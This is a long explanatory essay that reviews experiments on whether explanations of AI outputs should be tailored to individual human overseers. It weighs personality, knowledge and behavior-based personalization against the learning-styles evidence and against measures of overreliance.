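# Should AI explanations be personalized to the individual human overseer?

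## What personalizing an explanation means, and when it could help

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on these two activities and judges oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Overseers often lack the time or knowledge to redo the AI's task, so they rely on an explanation, which is anything presented alongside the output that helps them judge it. Most designers build one explanation for everyone. Personalization, or tailoring, means showing different overseers different explanations of the same output, based on the designer's or the system's assumptions about each of them.

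### One sentence to check, many ways to explain it

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked raters to judge whether single sentences from the company's Gemini chatbot models were accurate. The raters came from Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and could search the web themselves. Some also had an AI assistant that had already researched the sentence, and what they saw of its work varied by group. One group saw only its search results. Another also saw the quotations it had picked out as evidence. Others saw its reasoning about each factual claim, its verdict, its confidence score, or some mixture. One group saw a small debate, with one write-up arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

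Other experiments use different kinds of explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had high-school graduates judge an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics exam questions. Some participants read the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), some read a summary of the trace, and others read a rationale that a second model wrote afterwards, either defending the answer or arguing both for and against it. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked 149 people to check a program that flags toxic comments, with the ten most influential words highlighted in each comment. The fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares an explanation of the AI's verdict with an explanation of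 its uncertainty. Explanations can also be critiques, in which an AI points out flaws in an output, or interpretability outputs, which come from measurements of a model's internal workings. A reasoning trace is text that the model produced, not a measurement of this kind, though the two are easily confused. Palod and colleagues warn that the trace is not necessarily a faithful record of the computation.

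An explanation's form can change while its content stays the same. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 undergraduates worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, most with a planted error. Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 80.6% for those who stepped through highlighted text, 82.5% for those with a code-like layout, and 85.6% for those with a diagram. The three newer formats also shared features such as color coding and a problem summary, and did not differ significantly from one another. The improvement over plain text was large, but it involved no personalization, since each student saw one format chosen at random. A team that believed the result would replace the plain text for everyone.

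### Five things an explanation could fit

*From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories in human-computer interaction, recommends fitting explanations to users' knowledge, cognitive styles and task goals. It helps to consider these separately, because a designer learns about each in a different way and can make different mistakes about each.

An explanation can be personalized to the overseer's cognitive style or personality. A cognitive style is a supposedly stable way of taking in information, such as verbal or visual, intuitive or analytic; "learning styles" are the version of this idea used in education. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that advised people on investments adapted its reply length, signposting, punctuation, tone and hedging to each person's profile on the Big Five, a standard five-trait model of personality. The evidence about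 the companies was the same for everyone.

An explanation can also be personalized to what the user already knows. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that remembers its past interactions with a user and uses them to estimate which information would be new to that user. Unlike a style, which is supposed to last, a person's knowledge changes. In the rater pool that Jain and colleagues used, accuracy without any assistant rose from 75.1% in the first wave of experiments to 82.7% in the third.

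Job role overlaps with knowledge, but *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) gives good reason to keep them separate, with a framework that describes what people know separately from their goals and tasks. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, while a compliance officer uses many patients' reports to decide whether the model needs retraining. They would want different explanations even if they had the same training. Arguably this is a weak form of personalization, since they are answering different questions. Broad profiles can also be hard to write for. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model wrote explanations for AI experts, domain experts and non-experts, and in a construction case study independent readers matched an explanation to its intended profile only about half the time.

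A system can also personalize explanations based on the overseer's behavior. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted misinformation in a chatbot's replies and observed how people worked with it. People who absorbed little of the misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after verifying a reply. Those who absorbed a lot kept going back to the chatbot's text. Software could log such habits without a questionnaire.

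Finally, overseers can choose the kind of explanation they get, though their choice may depend on how busy the shift is at least as much as on the person. One participant in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), a design study that involved caregivers, reported that users put up with more detail on quiet evening shifts and wanted only the bottom line when busy. An overseer may also like a format but make more mistakes with it. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, built a system for a simulated self-driving car that takes account of both the passenger's yes-or-no feedback on each type of explanation and the passenger's mistakes.

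### What counts as helping

Jain and colleagues' results show why a single accuracy figure can mislead. On the sentences where the AI assistant was least confident, when it was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict gave the right rating 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without an assistant. When the assistant was wrong, though, the raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than the unassisted ones. This is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output, whereas underreliance means rejecting a right one. Of the nine kinds of assistance, only search results plus quoted evidence helped when the assistant was right (79.3%) without hurting when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% for unassisted raters).

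Studies need at least two numbers: the share of wrong outputs that people catch and the share of correct outputs that they accept. Someone could get a perfect score on the first by rejecting everything, or on the second by accepting everything. Nine of every ten solutions in Zhou and colleagues' experiment contained an error, so a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average for any format. The students also had to name the faulty step, and they did so correctly 85.2% of the time with diagrams and 66.1% with plain text, so blind rejection can't fully explain their scores. But the experiment provides very little evidence about whether diagrams help people accept correct solutions.

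Palod and colleagues showed participants equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With no explanation, participants accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. A one-sided rationale raised both figures, to 74.0% and 58.0%. Arguments for and against the answer raised acceptance of right answers to 67.7% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 46.9%, the lowest in any condition. A summary of the reasoning had similar but smaller effects (66.0% and 51.0%). The full trace raised acceptance of right answers to 75.0% but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones (54.0%). With 25 people per condition, the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

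Time is another common measure, but it means little by itself. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers using a full source document, passages retrieved from it, or an AI explanation. The passages saved time at comparable quality. The explanation was also quick to use, but people relied on it too much and were less accurate.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on limited working memory. Researchers often measure it by self-report. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), 455 participants rated three statements, such as "Understanding the AI was mentally demanding", and the average rating was the cognitive load score.

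Felt understanding and trust are also ratings, and both can be poor measures of how well people actually understand or use a system. Nimmo and colleagues asked participants how well they understood the comment-flagging system, then tested them with twelve questions. Their ratings and test scores were almost uncorrelated (0.014). Trust correlated weakly with felt understanding (0.204) and barely at all with test scores (0.029). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI when they should. For instance, a person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

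Oversight should be judged by how many errors the overseer catches and how many correct outputs they accept, weighted by how much harm each mistake does. Missing a brain hemorrhage, for example, is worse than taking an unnecessary second look at a scan. The time available limits how much the overseer can check, and high mental load presumably means that their checking will get worse over a long shift. Their trust and sense of understanding are useful to the extent that they rise when outputs are right and fall when outputs are wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a similar standard for an AI's justifications, which is whether they help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

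### When a difference between people is worth acting on

Suppose researchers find that diagrams help one group of overseers more than another. It is tempting to read this as a case for tailoring. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, show why it is not enough. Their subject is marketing messages, but the logic carries over directly. If diagrams are best for both groups, even by different margins, everyone should get diagrams. Personalization pays only with a crossover interaction, where one format is best for one group and a different format is best for another. The amount it can pay is:

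value = sum over groups of (share of overseers × best result for that group) − best result from one format for everyone

Here are two cases with invented numbers. Group A makes up 60% of overseers and group B the other 40%. The figures are percentages of errors caught.

| Invented case | Group A: text / diagrams | Group B: text / diagrams | Text for all | Diagrams for all | Best format for each group | Value |
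|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crossover | 70 / 74 | 78 / 80 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 0 |
| Crossover | 70 / 74 | 80 / 72 | 74.0 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 2.4 |

In the first case, group B is better at the job and gains less from diagrams, but tailoring still adds nothing. In the second, group B does better with text. Giving everyone text catches 74% of errors, and matching the format to the group catches 76.4%. That gain of 2.4 percentage points is the most tailoring could add, because it assumes that the system puts every overseer in the right group.

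Shchetkina and Berman also work out the case where people vary continuously instead of falling into two groups. They assume that results under each of two formats follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The expected gain from giving each person their better format is then:

gain = θ × φ(d/θ) − d × [1 − Φ(d/θ)], with θ = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

Here d is the average gap between the formats, σ is how much individuals' results vary under each format, and ρ is the correlation between a person's results with the two formats. φ and Φ are the height of the standard normal curve at a given point and the area under it to the left of that point. The gain grows with σ and shrinks as d or ρ rises.

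The gain from matching people to formats shrinks as the correlation between their performance in each format rises. For example, with an invented average gap of 5 points and a spread of 10, perfect matching adds about 3.5 points if performance with text doesn't predict performance with diagrams (ρ = 0), but only about 0.3 if the correlation is 0.9. A careful checker is probably fairly careful in any format, so the second figure may be closer to the truth for oversight, though that is a guess.

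Gains from personalization also vary in field experiments. Shchetkina and Berman reanalyzed two large experiments with text messages that encouraged flu vaccination. Choosing a message for each person beat the best single message by a relative 4% in one experiment and 18% in the other. They attribute most of the difference to greater variation in how people responded to the same message in the second experiment, in large part because it had richer data about each person, including vaccination history.

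Palod and colleagues found something like a crossover. On problems that participants said they already knew how to solve, they judged 79.2% of answers correctly with a summary of the AI's reasoning and 61.5% with arguments for and against. On problems they thought they might solve given time, they judged 51.8% correctly with the summary and 64.0% with the arguments. These percentages rest on few judgments, since each person saw only eight problems, spread over three levels of familiarity. And on the problems people knew how to solve, they did as well with no explanation (80.0%) as with any explanation.

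People who disagree about personalization could all accept this arithmetic and still disagree about where the crossovers are, or whether there are any. One position is that explanations should match an overseer's personality and thinking style, because people take in the same material in different ways. Another is that everyone in a given role should get the same explanation, since lay users, as Nimmo and colleagues put it, "may be more similar to each other than different". A third is that explanations should be adjusted to what the overseer already knows about the subject. A fourth is that they should be adjusted to how the overseer behaves, especially their mistakes, rather than to traits or labels.

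## The case for matching explanations to personality and thinking style

Researchers who want to fit explanations to personality and thinking style point out that people treat the same explanation very differently. Some read every page, some glance at it, and some never open it. A designer who tests one version on the average user may not notice the people who get nothing from it. Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia has built much of the case around an AI tutor that explains its own hints.

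Two traits matter most in that work. Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Researchers measure it by asking people how well statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun" describe them. Conscientiousness, one of the Big Five traits, is roughly how organized people are and how dedicated to their goals. In 2021 Conati and her coauthors compared students who could open explanations of the tutor's hints with students who got the hints alone. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) recounts that students low in conscientiousness learned more with the explanations, while highly conscientious students learned more without them. This reversal was in learning, not just in preference, so it is probably the best evidence that personality matters here. Students low in need for cognition also engaged less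 with the explanations than those high in it.

Most of the other early findings that Bahel and colleagues cite are about which explanations people prefer. Kouki and colleagues found that the kind of explanation people preferred for a recommendation depended on their neuroticism. Naveed and colleagues found that rational and intuitive decision makers preferred different explanations of recommended cameras. Millecamp and colleagues built a music recommender that adapted its explanations to three traits. Listeners with little musical expertise preferred text alone, while those low in openness preferred text with graphs. Hostetter and colleagues, by contrast, found that personalization improved learning. Their tutor for probability exercises justified its suggestions in a single sentence, which differed between students who wanted to learn and students who wanted to finish quickly.

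*Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) gives one reason thinking style could matter. People with a rational style explore information thoroughly before deciding, so they should get more out of an explanation they can dig into. People with an intuitive style decide quickly on first impressions, so a good first view may be all they want. This is plausible for shopping, but how to apply it to oversight is less clear, because the overseer who decides on first impressions may be the one who needs slowing down. A designer can match an explanation to a trait by catering to it or, as Conati's group chose to do, by compensating for it, and the two can require opposite designs.

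### The tutoring experiment

The tutor teaches university students an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, such as sudoku, in which every variable must be given a value without breaking any rules. It tracks how students use its tools and offers hints, such as trying a function they have neglected. In the original version, a button under each hint opened the first of six pages explaining why the tutor gave that hint and how it calculated the scores behind it.

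Bahel and colleagues kept the content of those pages but changed how students came across them. The first page opened automatically next to the hint. If a student tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds, a box appeared that described the value of reading it and asked whether they wanted to leave. The 27 seconds came from the 2021 experiment, where it was the median time that students high in need for cognition spent on the explanations.

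They recruited 39 students who scored below the median on both need for cognition and conscientiousness. The new version was used by 23 students and the original by 16. Everyone read a textbook chapter, took a test, solved three problems with the tutor while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and took a second test. Three students who used the new version never received a hint, so they were left out of the analysis.

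Students engaged much more with the new version. Fourteen of 20 went past the first page of the explanations, compared with 3 of 16 for the original version, where only 7 opened the explanations at all. After excluding outliers and students with missing eye-tracking data, students with the new version looked at the explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds for the original group. The warning box probably contributed little to the increase, since 7 of the 10 students who saw it dismissed it.

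Students with the new version also learned far more, gaining on average 70% of the marks still available to them after the first test, compared with 20% in the original group. The standardized effect was 2.88, and Bahel and colleagues count 1.2 as very large. It's hard to believe that opening a window automatically has such a large effect, and a larger replication would probably find a smaller one. Students with the new version also said they understood the hints better in general. They tended to rate the explanations as more confusing and distracting, but those differences were not statistically significant. Across both groups, students who spent longer reading tended to learn more (a moderate correlation of 0.5), but the two students in the original group who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little.

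The main problem is that every student in the experiment was low in both traits. Nobody who was highly conscientious or loved hard thinking used the new version, so the experiment can't show whether the new design suits a particular kind of person or is simply better than hiding an explanation behind a button. The answers of the nine students who never opened the original explanations partly support the second reading. Three hadn't noticed the button, four saw no need for an explanation, and two wanted to concentrate on the problem. Failing to notice a button has at least as much to do with interface design as with personality, and a designer could fix it for everyone.

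Proponents can argue from the 2021 result that if optional explanations made highly conscientious students learn less, opening them automatically might make things worse for those students. This is a reasonable prediction, but testing it would take an experiment with both versions and both kinds of student. The new design has shown a benefit for the students it was meant for, but without that experiment nobody knows whether tailoring it to them beats giving it to everyone. The study of the new design also measured how well students learned an algorithm, which is a different skill from noticing when a hint is wrong, as an overseer needs to do.

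### Need for cognition in loan decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, used a task much closer to oversight. They had 288 people decide whether to approve loan applications. One group worked without AI. The others saw an AI's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy, and most of these groups also saw one of four explanations:

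- similar past applications
- a chart of how much each detail counted for or against the decision
- an if-then rule
- "counterfactuals", which are changes to the application that would have reversed the AI's decision

Each participant judged eight practice applications with feedback, then eight more without it. The AI was wrong about three of the last eight. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

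Cau and Spano split participants at the median into 143 people with low need for cognition and 145 with high. They expected the high group to make better decisions when given explanations and to find the work easier. They found neither effect (p = 0.78 for accuracy and 0.47 for cognitive load), and using participants' exact need-for-cognition scores instead of two groups made no difference. The accuracy result is fairly informative for a null result, because a rough calculation from their figures suggests that the high group did between 4 percentage points worse and 6 points better than the low group. Cau and Spano had also predicted that the low group would care more about the AI's recommendation and scores than about the explanation, but both groups ranked the applicant's details first, the explanation second and the AI's recommendation and scores last.

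Participants in this experiment who had an AI accepted its wrong recommendations about 77% of the time, and 85% of the time for one of the three applications. Enjoying hard thinking doesn't seem to have protected people from this overreliance.

But a proponent could fairly object that the experiment didn't test personalization. Cau and Spano compared the two groups' overall performance, but they report no test of whether the best explanation depended on need for cognition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people low in need for cognition judged 55% of applications correctly with rules and 49% with charts, and that people high in it did the reverse. Both groups would average 52%, so the comparison would show no difference, even though tailoring would improve accuracy by 3 points. A reversal of this size would have been hard to detect even with the right test, because each of the six conditions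 had only about 24 people of each type.

Cau and Spano recommend tailoring explanation styles to users' personality traits, although their experiment doesn't support this for need for cognition. They suggest two reasons why they found no difference. The task may have been too hard for the trait to matter, since participants had to weigh eleven details in an unfamiliar field. Or need for cognition may be a poor predictor of how people decide with an AI. They mention other experiments, on job applications, exercise recommendations and identifying periods of art, that point to the second reason.

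Their review of earlier work contains another possibility, which I think deserves more attention than either.

In a 2019 experiment by Millecamp and colleagues, explanations of song recommendations made people low in need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people high in it less confident. Participants had to open those explanations themselves. In a follow-up where the explanations were always visible, need for cognition no longer affected how people perceived them. Bahel and colleagues' original group fits this pattern, since most of those students never clicked the button. Perhaps the trait mainly affects whether people open an explanation, and matters much less once they see it. If so, designers could address the difference by showing the explanation to everyone. But in a nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, people high in need for cognition learned more from explanations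 that they didn't have to request.

### Other traits and other formats

*Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison of formats. It compared two ways of explaining the recommendations of a system that suggests videos and articles to students. Both explanations gave the same information, but one used colored bands, bar charts and word clouds, while the other used sentences and percentages. All 54 participants tried both, then rated their sense of control, their trust in the system, their satisfaction and how transparent the system seemed.

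The visual version scored higher than the text version on trust (5.64 against 5.28 out of 7) and satisfaction (4.21 against 4.01 out of 5), with no significant difference on the other two ratings. When asked directly, 46 people preferred the visual version and 6 preferred text. Ain and colleagues then tested whether the results depended on the Big Five, need for cognition, rational or intuitive style, familiarity with charts, or technical expertise. Need for cognition made no difference. Agreeable people felt more in control with the visual version, and conscientious people trusted it more and were more satisfied with it. The visual version raised trust by 0.42 points among people with the least intuitive thinking style and by 0.07 among those with the most intuitive.

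None of these is a crossover, because the visual version's advantage shrank for some people but no group clearly did better with text. By the arithmetic of the previous section, everyone should therefore get the visual version. Even the differences in the size of the advantage are uncertain. Ain and colleagues found four interactions out of a possible forty (ten characteristics by four ratings), and all four were fairly weak, although they had corrected for multiple testing. They conclude that personalizing the format by Big Five traits "may not be necessary". Some of the same researchers had been more favorable to tailoring four years earlier. In *Is More Always Better?*, Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) found that people's perceptions of more and less detailed explanations varied with the type of user and the goal of the explanation, and they recommended designing for the user's context.

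All of this evidence is about people's perceptions. Ain and colleagues say the visual version produces "appropriate trust", meaning trust that rises when the system is right and falls when it's wrong. But they measured trust with a questionnaire and didn't compare people's responses to good and bad recommendations, so an overseer who trusts a colorful display more may just be easier to mislead.

In *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, Farmer and Ho (2025) measured performance, which is a more relevant outcome than trust or satisfaction. People guessed geographic locations with an AI's help, and the study examined when a person and an AI together would beat either one alone. Farmer and Ho found that openness and experience interacted with the type of explanation, and they take this as a reason to explore tailoring. But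 such an interaction can arise even when the same explanation is best for everyone, so it doesn't by itself show that different people need different explanations.

In *On the Influence of Cognitive Styles on Users' Understanding of Explanations*, Riefle, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) gave different people different types of AI explanation, and measured both how well they understood them and how well they thought they did. The initial results show substantial differences between rational and intuitive thinkers. Measuring understanding is better than asking people which format they like, but the same caution applies here. If rational thinkers understand every type of explanation better, the finding shows who needs more help. It wouldn't show that they need a different explanation. People can also understand an explanation without catching an error in it.

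### Have researchers just tried the wrong traits?

Proponents can reply that these are early experiments with a handful of traits and formats, and that a few disappointing results don't refute the whole idea. Cau and Spano suggest trying curiosity, open-minded thinking and AI literacy in place of need for cognition, and also looking beyond personality altogether. The reply has some merit, because most combinations of trait, format and task are untested, and Nimmo and colleagues, who found few links between personal characteristics and understanding, studied only one kind of system.

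But this reply can be made after any null result, because there is always another trait to try. The more combinations of trait and format researchers test, the more will look promising by chance. It would be much more persuasive if a study named a trait and two formats in advance, predicted which people would catch more errors with the first format and which with the second, and then found that pattern.

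*Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026), an experiment with 122 people, provides the best evidence that an untried basis for personalization might work. Participants first wrote how they interpreted four everyday offers, such as a phone plan and a meal-kit delivery. Software estimated which of six kinds of information, including price, access and availability, each person emphasized. Participants then read explanations of recommended leisure activities. Each explanation consisted of six short sentences, which were worded the same for everyone but appeared in different orders. The personalized version began with the kinds of information the person had emphasized and placed two kinds they tended to mention together next to each other.

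After the explanation disappeared, participants answered two questions about it. They got 86.5% right when the order came from their own profile, 66.0% when it came from another participant's, and 63.9% when it came from the average of everyone else's. They got 73.0% right when a language model received their profile and chose the order itself. The order had no detectable effect on whether people accepted the recommendation.

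The comparison with another participant's profile makes this a much better test of personalization than the others in this section. Each person's profile was also the borrowed profile for exactly one other person, so the same set of orders appeared in both conditions. The 20-point gap therefore has to come from the match between the order and the reader, which is what a crossover requires, and not from some orders being better for everyone.

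The gap is surprisingly large for reordering six sentences that people typically looked at for about 40 seconds, so the result needs replicating. The questions tested short-term memory as well as comprehension. More importantly for proponents of traits, the profile summarizes what a person emphasized in four pieces of writing. That isn't a personality trait or a thinking style, and Munduku and Negre don't assume that it stays fixed. If the result holds up, it arguably supports adjusting explanations to people's past behavior more than it supports using personality questionnaires.

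This method may also be less useful in oversight because it puts first what a person already pays attention to. An overseer who tends to skip over an applicant's existing debts would find them near the bottom of the explanation. If the AI misjudged those debts, an order that ignored the overseer's habits might be safer.

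## The case for giving everyone the same explanation

People who would give every overseer the same explanation can accept that overseers differ, for example that some click on explanations and others never do. They argue that a team will still catch more errors by finding the best explanation for a job and giving it to everyone who does that job. Their main evidence comes from education, where teachers and test publishers have spent decades trying to fit lessons to students' "learning styles".

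That effort is based on the matching hypothesis, the claim that people do better when material comes in the form that fits their style. Visual learners should get pictures or text, and auditory learners should get speech. *Matching Learning Style to Instructional Method* (Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal, 2015) cites a 2012 survey in which 94% of educators believed this. Giving charts to visual overseers and prose to verbal ones is nearly the same proposal, so the classroom record of matching is the closest precedent.

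### What a fair test requires

Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, set out what an experiment would have to do before a school had any reason to act on learning styles:

1. Sort people into two or more groups by learning style.
2. Within each group, randomly assign people to one of at least two teaching methods.
3. Give everyone the same test.
4. Find that the method that works best for one group is different from the method that works best for another.

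The fourth requirement is a crossover interaction. This standard is generous in one respect, because Pashler and colleagues would have accepted a crossover opposite to the one the matching hypothesis predicts. If visual learners did best with speech and auditory learners with pictures, the hypothesis would be false, but a school could still use the result.

There are several thousand articles on learning styles, but apart from a computer-training study mentioned in a footnote, Pashler and colleagues found only one experiment that arguably met all four requirements. In that experiment, Sternberg and colleagues sorted gifted high-school students by whether they were strongest in analytical, creative or practical thinking, then randomly assigned them to different versions of a summer psychology course. Students whose version matched their strength did better on two of three kinds of assessment.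 But this analysis used only 112 of the 324 students and left out some unusual scores for unspecified reasons, and the researchers didn't report the plain average marks in each condition.

Better experiments found no benefit from matching teaching to people's learning styles. Massa and Mayer gave students a computer lesson on electronics, with help screens that contained either extra text or diagrams, and measured the students' styles in nearly 20 ways. The students' questionnaire answers predicted which kind of help they would choose, but they did no better with the help that matched their preferences. Cook and colleagues tested a different kind of style on 123 medical residents. They predicted that some would learn more if they saw the problem before the relevant facts and others if they saw it afterwards, but found no support for this.

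Rogowsky and colleagues later designed an experiment around Pashler's requirements. Adults with college degrees took a standard learning-styles questionnaire, then either listened to part of a nonfiction book or read it on a screen. They took a written test straight afterwards and another two weeks later. Matching the format to a person's style made no significant difference on either test, and the small differences that appeared favored the mismatched format. The evidence is limited because each combination of style and format had only 10 or 11 people. With groups that small, the results don't rule out a benefit from matching of half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how spread out people's scores are).

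### Two very different averages

Researchers have since pooled the experiments and still disagree. In *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?*, Hattie and O'Leary (2025) drew on 17 meta-analyses, each combining many studies. They estimated that matching teaching to students' learning styles has an average effect of d = 0.04, or 4% of a standard deviation. This would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

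Hattie and O'Leary also report an average correlation of 0.24 from studies that ask whether students with certain styles get better results. These studies don't test whether matching teaching to a student's style helps, and Hattie and O'Leary argue that they often confuse styles with learning strategies. For instance, a student who reports that she likes to connect new ideas to old ones may be describing a habit that would help anybody. Hattie told EducationHQ, an education news site, that researchers sympathetic to learning styles have been moving from matching studies toward these correlational ones. If so, more positive findings would be little evidence for tailoring explanations.

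*Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) reports a much more favorable estimate. It includes only experiments that compared matched with unmatched instruction for styles such as visual and auditory, 21 in all, with 1,712 participants. Matching improved results by an average of about 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). That would move a typical student from the 50th to about the 63rd percentile, a gain many schools would welcome.

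Other reviews' findings are closer to Hattie and O'Leary's. Aslaksen and Lorås (2018), in *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, pooled a smaller set of experiments and found no overall improvement from matching. The Education Endowment Foundation, which reviews teaching research for schools, updated its review in October 2025 and found no studies rigorous enough to include. *Learning styles*, a guide from Australian Catholic University, describes a 2015 meta-analysis by Peterson and Meissel that is more relevant to AI explanations than most of this literature. Peterson and Meissel covered 15 studies of cognitive styles, comparing people who think in words with people who think in images, and people who see wholes with people who see parts, and found average effects close to zero.

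But the choice between 0.04 and 0.32 matters less than it seems to, because even the larger figure doesn't show that anyone should tailor.

### How an average can mislead

One of the experiments that Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger included, by Ge, taught grammar to 140 college students through web pages with either narration or on-screen text. Text worked better for both auditory and visual learners. Auditory learners did 0.74 standard deviations worse with their matched format, narration, while visual learners did 1.20 standard deviations better with theirs, text. The simple average of the two effects is +0.23, which looks like a modest success for matching, even though a teacher who switched the auditory learners to narration would have harmed them.

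A little algebra shows what the average measures. Call the general advantage of text over narration *m*, and the extra benefit of getting one's own format *k*. Then:

visual learners' gain from matching = k + m = 1.20

auditory learners' gain from matching = k − m = −0.74

Solving these gives k = 0.23 and m = 0.97. The average of the two gains is always k, because m cancels out. But tailoring beats a single format only when k is larger than m (ignoring m's sign), since otherwise the same format is better for both groups. In Ge's experiment, k may well reflect a real effect, because visual learners gained more from text than auditory learners did, but it was far too small to outweigh the general advantage of text.

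Two other experiments support Ge's result. In both, one format was much better for both groups. Rassaei (2018) had people learning English read passages in which the definitions of new words were available as either text or audio. Cuevas and Dawson asked students to remember statements by either picturing them or thinking about how they would sound. But Kassaian, who had students learn new vocabulary by hearing or seeing the words, found that each group did better with a different format. The gains below are in standard deviations, and the Rassaei and Kassaian rows each show one of several tests.

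| Experiment | Auditory learners' gain from matching | Visual learners' gain from matching | Simple average (k) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge | −0.74 | +1.20 | +0.23 | Text for everyone |
| Rassaei | +2.02 | −1.48 | +0.27 | Audio for everyone |
| Cuevas and Dawson | −2.87 | +2.13 | −0.37 | Picturing for everyone |
| Kassaian | +0.78 | +0.80 | +0.79 | Each group's own format |

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found crossovers like Kassaian's in 11 of 42 learning outcomes, or 26%. They counted a crossover whenever at least two groups did better with their matched format, by any margin. If neither style nor format made any difference, each group's result would be a coin toss, and two groups would both do better with their matched format 25% of the time.

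The count is about what chance would produce, though not every crossover is necessarily a fluke. Kassaian's gains are large for both groups, and similar gains appeared in an experiment with captions on a video lecture. Some of the others are much less convincing. One came from 13 students, another from 18 trainee pilots, and in a third, with 139 fifth-graders, the gains were only 0.11 and 0.08. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger looked for something the crossover experiments had in common and found nothing. They also note that most of these experiments fell short of the quality standards they used, but so did 16 of the 21 experiments overall, largely because researchers hadn't reported how reliable their tests were.

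There are two more reasons to doubt that the average of 0.32 would hold in a workplace. First, 85% of the studies dropped some participants because their style scores were too mixed to classify. Rogowsky and colleagues couldn't classify 53 of their 121 participants as either auditory or visual, and an employer would have to give explanations to people like them too. Second, merely telling people that they have a style may change how they perform. Moser and Zumbach gave students a style test and then falsely told them that they were visualizers or verbalizers. The students scored higher when the material matched the invented label, but matching it to their real test results didn't help. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis gave people the style questionnaire before the lesson, so expectations could account for part of the average.

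### Improvements that need no matching

Even if the full 0.32 were real, a designer would have to ask what else the same effort could buy. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger compare it with changes that give every student the same improved lesson:

| Change | Average gain (standard deviations) | Versions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking the words that go with a picture instead of printing them | 0.70 | One |
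| Removing interesting but irrelevant material | 0.33 | One |
| Splitting a lesson into parts that learners work through at their own pace | 0.32 | One |
| Matching the format to learning style | 0.32 | At least two, plus a test of each person's style |

These figures are about learning and come from different sets of studies, so their exact ranking is only weak evidence. But cutting irrelevant material from an AI's explanation takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to fill in a questionnaire first. The diagrams and step-by-step displays that Zhou and colleagues tested on worked mathematics problems were also improvements of this kind.

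A single explanation can also contain more than one format. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger recommend combining words with relevant pictures for all students, which would serve both visual and verbal learners without anyone having to sort them. It also helps people who can't use one of the formats, such as a colorblind overseer reading a color-coded chart. But designers may take this as permission to show everything at once, and hide the error among material that nobody has time to read.

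### Eight characteristics of comment reviewers

The learning-styles experiments studied students, but Nimmo and colleagues asked a related question about people who check an AI's work. In their experiment on flagged comments, introduced in the first section, participants had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could. They could correct both the program's verdict and the importance it gave to particular words. The researchers then tested whether eight characteristics (age, gender, experience with AI, and the Big Five personality traits) predicted how much participants engaged with the task, how much they trusted the program, how well they thought they understood it, and how well they actually did.

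Only age and openness were related to actual understanding. In the model that combined age with the personality traits, scores out of 15 were about half a mark lower for each additional ten years of age and for each additional point of openness on a seven-point scale. Age and all five traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in understanding. None of the eight characteristics predicted engagement.

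The openness result is odd, since one would expect curious people to understand an unfamiliar system better. Nimmo and colleagues suspect a measurement problem, because their ten-item personality questionnaire is known to be weak on openness. The result could also be due to chance. Testing eight characteristics against four outcomes takes 32 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would look significant even if there were no real effects. The age result is statistically stronger and less likely to be due to chance.

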